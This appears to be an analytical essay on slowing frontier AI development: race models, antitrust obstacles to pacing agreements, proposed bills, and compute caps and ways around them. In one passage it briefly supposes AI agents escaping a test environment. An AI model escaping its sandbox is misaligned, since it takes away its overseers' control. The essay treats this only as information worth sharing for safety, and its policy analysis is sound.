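Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out the September plan. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access there since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. It is too early to tell whether six people can track research across a whole company.

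On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced further steps and outlined a law that would require similar ones. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help with research on later models, except for safety work. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

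The proposed law also answers part of Karpf's objection. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute. A developer whose model crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety would have to stop training or deploying it. The leading developer would normally be the first to face this requirement. But Amodei suggested no values for the thresholds, and if they were set high enough, no developer would have to stop.

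The six-week delay is a real but limited sacrifice. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called it "very substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, falling six weeks behind would lower a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to about 31.1% if it had been level with two rivals. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence of voluntary restraint than the pauses earlier in the year. However, Anthropic presents its measures as experiments and has not promised to keep them.

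Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a Reuters report that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the fear that shareholders will immediately punish any delay.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so Amodei's first essay had not stopped competitors from releasing models quickly. These releases came before Anthropic announced its delay and therefore don't show how Google responded to it.

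Amodei hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic without a formal agreement. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down about the Anthropic practices that attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. He calls this a "race to the top". He also admits that it works better when Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. thezvi argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices, and that the safety gain isn't worth the added speed if the practices are still inadequate.

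Rivals are also more likely to copy a practice if it involves little sacrifice. OpenAI quickly promised to accept embedded evaluators, which need not slow its work the way matching a six-week delay would. Amodei now says that voluntary measures aren't enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Punto Informatico expects a law on AI development to have a better chance of passing in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but notes that Trump could veto it.

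### Sharing the winner's gains

Developers could instead agree to make winning less valuable, which reduces the temptation to race without anyone having to measure speed. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one such agreement, the windfall clause, in which developers promise to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues added the clause to the 2013 race model.

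Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner donates, and d the fraction of a donated dollar's value that a developer feels it loses by not keeping it. At d = 0.2, donating a dollar is worth 80 cents to the developer. The clause changes the developers' enmity, e, to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

Suppose all capabilities are public, enmity (e) is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Without the clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. If d is 0.2 and the winner donates 65% of the prize, enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader chooses complete safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.87 despite the donation, because there is no longer any risk of disaster.

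The clause makes the race safer only if developers value the causes it funds. For a company that sees a donated dollar as a dollar lost, d is 1, and the formula gives the original enmity whatever share the winner donates. The clause then takes money from the winner without making the race any safer. In Bova and colleagues' typical case, two developers gain from donating everything only if they value a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more.

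Paying the losing developers avoids this difficulty. In the earlier two-developer example, paying the loser a little over 40% of the prize was enough to keep both careful, even if neither cared about anyone else. But a guaranteed payment for losing might attract companies that would otherwise have stayed out, so the agreement would need rules for who qualifies.

Either kind of sharing is hard to start and hard to enforce. A developer benefits when its rivals sign, whether or not it signs too. To solve this, Bova and colleagues propose a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has joined. A leader so far ahead that it already takes every precaution has nothing to gain from joining, so the best time to sign is before anyone has such a lead. The agreement has to be enforced after one company has won, when that company may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against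 it.

### Merging with a rival or helping the leader

A merger removes a competitor. In Gan's model, going from three racing developers to two lowers the share of compute they put into capability research from 50% to 11%, and the risk from 75% to 53%. But as in the 2013 model, the merged developer gains no strength from the merger. A real one would have both partners' chips and could use them to go faster. The risk with two developers is also far above the 6% under a common rule.

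A developer could also drop out and help whoever is ahead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a careful project that shared its values if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

The 2013 model shows why this might help. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, enmity is 1 and everyone knows these figures. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.1. If the second team drops out, the leader is 0.5 ahead of its nearest rival and can choose a safety level of 0.5, which cuts the risk of disaster from 90% to 50%.

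The second team's withdrawal would do the most good in a close race, but that is also when it has the best chance of winning, so it would need a large share of the leader's gains to withdraw. It would also have to accept that the leader was careful enough to deserve help, which is difficult when each developer believes it is the more careful one. And the public would have to trust a single company with less competition to restrain it.

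### Publishing findings at once

Gan found that developers in the model would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately. The contest would disappear because nobody could get ahead. The shared-hazard externality would disappear too, because each developer would face the same trade-off between time and danger as the whole industry. With three developers working from the same findings, one that does more research gets only a third of the time saving it would have got from working alone, and it adds a third of the extra danger that all three would add together.

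Gan gives three reasons why publication would achieve less in practice. Developers publish their findings late, which gives them a head start. They also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up that research. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals too.

Publication also needs enforcement. A developer that read everyone else's findings and hid its own would soon take the lead, so inspectors would have to look for unpublished research. The danger in Gan's model comes from misaligned AI, and the model leaves out criminals, who could use published findings to build dangerous systems.

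Sharing only safety findings would avoid most of these problems, and Amodei includes it in his "race to the top". It would make every developer's models safer, but each developer would still have as much to gain from getting ahead. In Gan's model, developers would respond by racing faster, which would cancel part of the added safety.

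## Antitrust law and exemptions for safety agreements

Developers that agree on a pace for AI development may also break antitrust (competition) law, which prohibits rivals from agreeing to produce less. Agreeing to slow AI development is very similar.

### The same delay for two reasons

Suppose three competing developers would each release a new model in January, and customers would gain $2 billion a month from the new models. If the developers agree to wait until April, their customers lose $6 billion. The developers might agree to this as a cartel, to keep selling their old models at full price, or because they are worried about safety and want to finish testing. If the tests lowered the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, they would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion, and the delay would be worth its cost.

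A court that saw only the contract and the release dates couldn't tell these agreements apart. Profits wouldn't help much either, because the careful developers would also earn more from their old models during the wait. In Gan's model of the race, the common rule sets exactly the pace that a single owner of all three developers would choose. That owner would ignore what customers lose by waiting, which is the kind of harm antitrust law is meant to prevent.

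### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. The ban requires an agreement, so Anthropic could lawfully postpone its own training run by six weeks, and a rival could copy the delay if it decided to do so independently. A violation can be a crime, and customers who sue successfully collect three times their losses.

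Under the per se rule, courts treat some agreements as illegal without examining their effect on the market. According to Holland & Knight, the rule covers price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and limiting output. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus petrol to support its price. They argued that they were ending ruinous competition, but the Supreme Court held that this was no defence.

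For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then respond by showing that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

A bare promise by three developers to train nothing above a certain capability until 2028 would probably fall under the per se rule, because it only limits output. The developers would have a better chance if they built a joint testing centre and agreed not to release a model until the centre had finished testing it. Lawyers call the waiting period an ancillary restraint, meaning a limit that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. A court would then apply the rule of reason and ask whether the developers could have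 run the centre with a shorter wait or none.

The developers' talk of a slowdown may count against them under antitrust law. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge told Clubic that they had put themselves in a difficult position and could instead have talked about writing safety protocols together, with later releases as a side effect. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each developer sets its own timetable. But the second promise sets no shared limit on speed, so each developer would gain as much as before from getting ahead.

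David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, is more hopeful. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so help competition. This makes sense if the catastrophe would destroy the market by killing its customers. But a judge would have to accept a forecast of the catastrophe, and experts' estimates of the danger differ widely.

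### Safety as a defence

The Supreme Court considered a very similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead engineers to cut corners and leave the public with dangerous buildings. As in the race models, each engineer would have to skimp because the others did, and only a rule for everyone could stop it.

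The Court rejected the defence without deciding whether the society was right about the danger. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, so competitors can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. If competition endangers the public in some industry, Congress can change the law. The Court reasoned similarly in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers for poor defendants in Washington, D.C., had refused new cases until the city raised their fees, and said that better pay would give their clients better representation. The Court held that their boycott was illegal per se.

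In the invented example, a court that followed *Professional Engineers* strictly would count the customers' $6 billion loss and ignore the $10 billion benefit. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed antitrust experts, thought the case arguably prevents agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for safety, and feared that allowing safety as a justification would let companies cite any other social goal. Other contributors thought the rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation.

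Unlike the engineers' code, a joint safety test for AI models need not hide prices from buyers. A test that helps customers tell reliable models from unreliable ones also improves competition, which counts in its favor under the rule of reason. That argument is much weaker for a joint limit on development speed, which mainly benefits the public at large. No court has yet ruled on such a limit for AI.

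### Carmakers who agreed not to do better

European regulators have fined companies for agreeing to limit pollution control, a goal similar to safety. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had worked together on systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. According to Clubic, the carmakers then agreed not to clean exhaust beyond what the law required, although their technology could do more. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, or about $1 billion. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

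The carmakers also used an agreement to end a race. Each would have had to spend more on cleaner exhaust if the others had, so they agreed that none would. This saved them money but harmed everyone who breathed the fumes. An AI pacing agreement would do nearly the reverse, limiting capability so that safety could catch up. But developers could also agree to test for no more than two weeks and call this a common safety standard. Roger Alford, the former Justice Department official, warned in Clubic that an agreement not to use safety measures could bring charges of quality fixing, in which competitors agree not to improve their products.

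A common safety standard should therefore set a minimum and leave each developer free to exceed it. That would answer the objection in the carmakers' case, but a pacing agreement must also limit how fast developers advance. A more capable model is a better product for most buyers, so a limit on capability could look like quality fixing.

EU law offers a safety agreement a possible exemption that the Sherman Act lacks. Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union permits an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Developers would still have to show that the added safety benefited customers enough to make up for the delay.

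### Routes to permission

Existing law offers AI developers several ways to cooperate. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that these allow more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. They give developers much less scope to agree on limits to how fast they develop AI.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, protects joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance pay only the plaintiff's actual losses if they lose a lawsuit, not three times as much. Developers could use the act to invent new tests together and share the results. It also partly protects bodies that write technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them. The act excludes agreements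 that restrict members' other research, except to protect confidential information, so a promise by each developer to slow its own training would fall outside it.

Developers could describe a plan in detail to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which would state whether the department currently intended to challenge it. The Federal Trade Commission gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter could in principle cover any kind of agreement, including one on development speed, but it would not bind state governments or private plaintiffs. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, judges in private cases may still find the agencies' views persuasive. Developers would also have to write down exactly what they want to do, which would be useful because nobody has yet published a complete pacing agreement.

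In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that sharing details of cyberattacks, such as the signature of a malicious program or a defence against it, was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. AI developers can cite this statement when they share technical information. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could tell Anthropic how its agents had escaped from a test environment. According to the Mondaq article, the statement doesn't cover prices, output or business plans, and doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate capabilities or release dates.

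The government can also sponsor the agreement. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the president or his delegates to convene companies to make voluntary agreements that serve national defence. The attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. Officials supervise the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the pandemic.

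Such an agreement could cover test results and safety standards if officials tied them to national defence. Limiting the speed of AI development would be a bolder use of a law that governments normally use to increase production. It would also require an administration that wanted a slowdown, and Trump has rejected one.

Informal approval from officials would not exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law. The companies in *Socony-Vacuum* argued that the government had known about their buying programme and gone along with it, but the Court said this gave them no immunity. The White House accord of September 2026, under which six companies are to meet regularly and set safety standards, therefore does not by itself protect those meetings.

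### What Congress has considered

A new statute could directly allow agreements to slow AI development. In July 2026, before Amodei's essay, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) described it as a narrow safe harbour for companies to share information about threats and coordinate their defences, and Banks stressed the danger of China stealing American technology. The bill's text goes further and would let two or more companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI.

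The agreement would have to aim exclusively at reducing certain security risks, including weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes such harms likely. Before they started, the companies would send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they wouldn't need its approval. If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of what they did had another purpose. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement, but it would have to show that the agreement was likely to increase the overall risk.

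An earlier House version, which Representative Bob Latta proposed in June, gave regulators more power (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Companies would notify both the Federal Trade Commission and the attorney general, and would lose the exemption if either found them "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". That is much easier for the government to show than that an agreement makes AI more dangerous. Latta's text also refers to sharing information to coordinate delays, while the Senate bill expressly covers agreements to delay.

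The table compares the routes. Courts haven't tested any of the existing laws on AI pacing, so the answers for those laws are interpretations of how each would probably apply.

| Route | Shared test results | Common safety standards | Joint limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-research act | Yes, within a joint project | Partly | No |
| Business review letter | Likely | Likely | Possible, but only if the department agrees |
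| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Technical threat information only | No | No |
| Government-sponsored agreement | Yes, if tied to national defence | Yes, if tied to national defence | Uncertain |
| Schiff–Banks bill | Yes, for the listed risks | Where the standard delays or limits AI work | Yes, after notice |

Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. But by early December there was no public sign that Congress had enacted one, and the agencies had not announced guidance on pacing or a review letter for an agreement between AI developers. The Justice Department issued guidance on AI on 3 December, but *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (STL.News, 2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies'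 internal compliance programmes.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI disagreed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Altman wrote that developers did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. The Indian Express reported that Chris Lehane said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that the three could talk about it without a waiver.

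Current and former officials were sceptical too. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was suspicious of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Giving his personal opinion, he called the combination "moat-digging", because regulation would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let existing companies cooperate. Lina Khan, his predecessor under President Biden, said that existing law already dealt with dangerous products and had no exception for AI.

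Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't forbid genuine cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September 2026, also thought existing law allowed enough cooperation. He offered to meet with any developer that had a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

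Much of this disagreement comes from the word "safety", which covers both a conversation about a software flaw and an agreement to train more slowly. Lehane and Kanter's answer is well supported for the conversation but doesn't address the agreement. If developers want a common limit on speed, Amodei is right that current law is an obstacle, though such a limit would require more than the "conversations" he mentioned. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

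Most experts in the Chamber of Commerce's survey opposed an exemption but wanted guidance or prompt review letters. Some thought Congress would write a rigid rule that technology would soon make obsolete, and one pointed out that agencies can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. That flexibility is a drawback for developers, because a company that gave up a lead after an agency's assurance could lose the assurance when officials change, and customers could still sue it for damages.

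### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through Amodei's essay and his rivals' public replies on the same day, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026).

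The plaintiffs' distinction fits the law well, because Section 1 applies only to agreements, even though a developer that slows down alone loses ground.

The plaintiffs may find it harder to prove that an agreement exists. An executive can publicly endorse a rival's essay without promising to follow it, and none of the executives named a date or a limit. The complaint also cites the July letter in which AI company employees asked the government to act. But under a doctrine that dates to a 1961 Supreme Court case, competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition.

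The subscribers must also show that they were harmed. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a comparable case in which consumers said that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. Subscribers to AI models would need to identify better models that they would otherwise have had sooner, and Google kept releasing new models after Amodei's essay.

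Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, since developers have to pay lawyers and hand over documents before they win. Clubic noted that a government investigation could take years and require millions of pages of records. This is a fair argument for giving developers some legal certainty through a statute or guidance, though only a statute could stop private suits.

### Is it a cartel?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and said their request was a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, objected that a few companies with common commercial interests shouldn't write the rules for everyone behind an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

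OpenAI has said that it doesn't need an exemption, which counts against the simplest version of this charge, because a company that wanted cover for a cartel would be unlikely to say that. But even if intentions were good in September, an exemption could outlast the executives who asked for it, and their successors might use it differently.

A joint delay can raise prices even if the developers never discuss prices. Suppose a new model usually lowers the price of the previous one from $10 to $6 for the same amount of work. If developers delay the new model by three months, customers pay $10 for three months longer. But developers that train less can use the spare chips to serve customers, and the larger supply should lower prices. The net effect on prices depends on how much compute the developers actually shift to serving customers, and the agreement might have to require that shift.

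Pacing agreements and price fixing also need similar enforcement. Most cartels are fragile because each member can gain by secretly cutting its price, just as a developer can gain by secretly training faster. Inspectors, regular meetings and penalties for cheating would make a pacing agreement more stable, and they could do the same for a cartel. An exemption that made pacing work would therefore make it easier for developers to collude on something else, because they would already be meeting and trusting each other's reports.

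An agreement's effect on entrants depends on whom it binds. If only the leaders slow down, smaller companies can catch up, so Gomez's company might gain. Smaller companies are in more danger when the leaders write standards that everyone must meet. If an outside evaluation costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but half of revenue for one that earns $100 million. Ferguson's suspicion of regulation combined with an exemption is most justified in this case. Limiting the costly requirements to the most capable models would remove much of the problem.

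Companies have used safety standards to exclude rivals before. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of a fire-safety code that many US states and cities adopted as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic lost by four votes. People with money at stake had decided the vote, whether or not plastic pipe was safe. The Supreme Court refused to give the steel companies antitrust immunity.

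### Conditions for an exemption

Government supervision would answer part of the cartel objection if officials had to approve an agreement and then monitor it. The Supreme Court requires such supervision when a US state lets competitors regulate their own trade. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a board of mostly practising dentists had ordered other businesses to stop whitening teeth, after dentists complained mainly about those businesses' low prices. Because no state official had reviewed the orders, the Court denied the board immunity and left the Federal Trade Commission's ruling against it in place. Under the Schiff–Banks bill, AI developers would have to notify the Justice Department, but no official would have to judge their plan before it took effect.

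The bill would also keep the notices secret. Hiding details that would help an attacker makes sense, but customers and smaller developers can't challenge an agreement they don't know about. It would probably be better to publish the restriction and who had signed it, while withholding the technical details.

An expiry date, which the Schiff–Banks bill lacks, would make developers justify the slowdown again as evidence about the danger changed. But developers hold back partly to avoid retaliation, and that threat weakens as a fixed end date approaches. Each would have reason to prepare secretly to race as soon as the limit lapsed. Congress could reduce this problem by having regulators review the agreement every year and end it only if they found that the danger had passed or that the agreement was doing more harm than good.

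Open membership would let any developer join on the same terms and stop the leaders from reserving shared safety research for themselves. Neither congressional text requires it. Open membership alone isn't enough, as the vote over plastic pipe showed, so people without a stake in any developer should have the final say on standards.

Finally, developers would have to keep prices, customers and product plans out of their discussions. The Senate bill expressly bans price fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging price information in its provision on sharing information, but not in its provision on joint delays. The requirement that an agreement serve only safety would exclude an open price cartel, but repeating the ban in the provision on joint delays would leave less room for dispute.

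Outside evaluators could act as intermediaries between AI developers, but they would have to be careful about what information they passed from one to another. The Legal 500 describes a case in which casino-hotels in Atlantic City fed confidential data on prices and bookings into the same pricing software. In July 2026 an appeals court revived a lawsuit that accused the hotels of using the software to fix room rates. The appeals court that covers California had rejected a similar claim against Las Vegas hotels in 2025, so the law isn't settled. An evaluator with staff inside several AI developers could play a role similar to the software's if it told one developer when another planned to release a model.

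### A legal limit instead of an exemption

Congress could avoid most of these difficulties by setting the limit itself. Developers don't violate the Sherman Act by obeying a federal law that requires them to slow down. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts preferred regulation in advance for this reason, and argued that the developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. A public law would also, at least formally, address Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules, though developers would lobby over its contents.

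In October, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to stop the release or use of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. This would need no agreement between competitors, but it would stop only particular models that were already close to causing a disaster, and developers would still race up to that point.

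Representative Lori Trahan has been rewriting a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would require developers to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new models. These requirements wouldn't limit developers' speed either, though regulators would need the same information to enforce a limit.

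## Compute caps and the developers outside them

Most proposals for laws to slow AI development set a compute cap, a ceiling on the compute a developer may use for training or research. Such a law has to limit something inspectors can measure, and chips are physical, expensive and countable. A model's capabilities are harder to limit because developers can't reliably predict them before training.

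### Prices against quantities

A cap suits a contest for rank because it can hold every developer back at once, so that none falls behind by slowing down. The government can also set a cap without knowing what leading is worth. It would need to know that to set a tax, because each developer compares the tax with what it would gain by getting ahead. In the earlier example with three developers, tripling the prize also tripled the charge for lost rank. But the best common pace in Gan's model is the same for both prizes, because one of the developers wins the prize whatever the pace.

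In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes and caps in general, assuming that the regulator doesn't know how much companies would gain from the activity it wants to restrict. Suppose a tax of $50 per unit of compute would lead developers to use 70 units if AI turned out to be very profitable and 30 if it didn't. If every unit does $50 of harm, the tax gives the right result in both cases, because developers use only the units worth more than the harm. A cap of 50 units would be too strict in the first case and too loose in the second. But if the harm is slight up to 50 units and disastrous beyond that, the tax leads to disaster whenever AI is very profitable, and the cap prevents it.

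Weitzman's rule is to prefer a cap to a tax when the harm from one more unit rises faster than the cost of cutting one more unit. The danger from AI may well rise steeply, as it does late in the takeoff in Gan's model. If each new AI model added about the same small risk as the one before, a tax would look better.

The size of the gain from a lead still matters for enforcement. A developer that would gain $15 billion from a month's lead will try harder to evade a cap than one that would gain $5 billion, so the government needs stronger inspections or heavier fines when the gain is larger.

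### Which caps erase a lead

Suppose the leading developer has 100 units of compute and its follower has 60. Each uses half for capability research and could put all of that half into a single training run. The table shows what four kinds of cap would do.

| Cap | Leader | Follower | The lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 30 units in a training run | Largest run falls from 50 to 30 | Largest run stays at 30 | Disappears for the largest run, but not for other research |
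| At most 60 units in total | Falls from 100 to 60 | Stays at 60 | Disappears |
| A 40% cut for everyone | Falls from 100 to 60 | Falls from 60 to 36 | Stays at 5 to 3 |
| At most 5% of compute for capability research | Research falls from 50 to 5 | Research falls from 30 to 3 | Stays at 5 to 3 |

The leader has the most reason to oppose a cap on total compute, because it gives up 40 units while the follower gives up none. The follower, or a new company that expected to grow to 60 units, could support the cap even if it saw no danger in AI.

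A ceiling on training runs restricts the leader less, because it can use its other 20 units of research compute for experiments. Most proposals also measure a run by its total computing operations, which lets the leader reach the ceiling sooner. If the leader reaches it in three months, a follower with 60% as much compute needs five. For two months, only the leader has a model of that size.

An equal percentage cut in compute can lengthen the leader's lead. Suppose the leader would finish its next system in 12 months and the follower in 15. If the cut halves both their speeds, they finish in 24 and 30 months, and the lead grows from three months to six. With the odds in Gan's model, the leader's chance of beating the follower would rise from 56% to 61%. The follower therefore has reason to object, especially if it was growing faster than the leader and the cut is a percentage of past compute.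 A new company has no past compute, so the law would have to specify how much it could use.

The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the group's "compute floors", which in its example would reserve 70% of a developer's compute for customers and 25% for published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for capability research. The leading developer would keep all its chips and could still earn money from them, so it may object to this cap less than to others.

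But a limit on the share would encourage developers to buy more chips, since a developer that doubled its compute could double its research. Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as safety research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could be classified either way.

In Gan's model, limiting capability research to 5% of compute would lengthen an 18-month takeoff to about 33 months. Limiting it to 25%, half the share developers use when racing, would lengthen the takeoff to only 22 months, because total compute keeps growing and halving the research share slows research by less than a third.

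### When less compute makes AI more dangerous

A cap can also make developers less careful. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, so a cap delays it. But whether a cap raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above a critical size, beyond which firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

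According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make the race safer when there are only a few firms, because developers then have enough for safety as well as speed. In such a market, a cap would delay the technology but make it more dangerous when it came, whereas in a market above the critical size, a cap would delay it and make it safer. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-developed the model, suggested that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain.

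Nobody has measured whether today's market is above or below the critical size. A government could reduce its exposure to this problem by capping compute only for capability research, leaving developers free to use as much as they liked on safety. Even a cap that made developers less careful might be worthwhile if researchers learned enough in the extra time.

### Ways around a cap

Under a cap on total compute, developers can move chips from serving customers to research. The leader in the example uses 50 of its 100 units for research. If the cap cut its total to 60, it could keep 50 for research and leave 10 for everything else. Its research wouldn't slow down, though it would lose most of its sales and might neglect safety.

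Under Gan's equations, if the government froze every developer's compute at the start of the takeoff, and developers kept half of it for capability research, the takeoff would last about 32 months instead of 18. If they raised that share to 95%, it would last only 23 months. Developers need revenue, so they would probably not go that far, but investors might fund part of the shift.

A cap on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model now needs ten times as much compute as the law allows, developers could train it legally in about two years at the slow end of that range, or about seven months at the fast end. A cap also makes a better algorithm more valuable, because rivals can no longer respond by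 using more chips. The contest for rank would therefore partly move from buying chips to improving algorithms.

Regulators could keep lowering the compute cap, but smaller training runs are easier to hide. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments would also need to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months. They could interview the fairly small number of people able to advance the most capable models. Interviews would work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

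A developer could also spread one training run across several sites, each too small for inspectors to monitor. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored sites or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Developers can also get better results from an existing model by letting it work longer on each problem. Doing this on a dangerous scale might need so much compute that only monitored sites would have enough.

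All these problems get worse once someone has trained a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it. The largest published models fit in about a terabyte, so anyone with the files can easily copy them. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it could hardly prove this to a rival. A cap on training is therefore much more useful before such a model exists.

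### Thresholds and true caps

Existing laws use compute thresholds to impose extra duties on developers, but they don't cap compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is treated as posing a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't limit how much compute it may use. California's SB 53 adds duties above 10^26 operations but doesn't prohibit training models that large.

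These thresholds rely on developers to report their own compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical way to check these figures. It also notes that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a frontier model trained with exactly the threshold amount of compute will have used one-sixteenth as much as frontier models released two years later.

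*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international control of AI, four of which set a maximum size for a training run. The strictest is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model, since developers had already built 50 to 100 models above the main limit by mid-2025. One of these was China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

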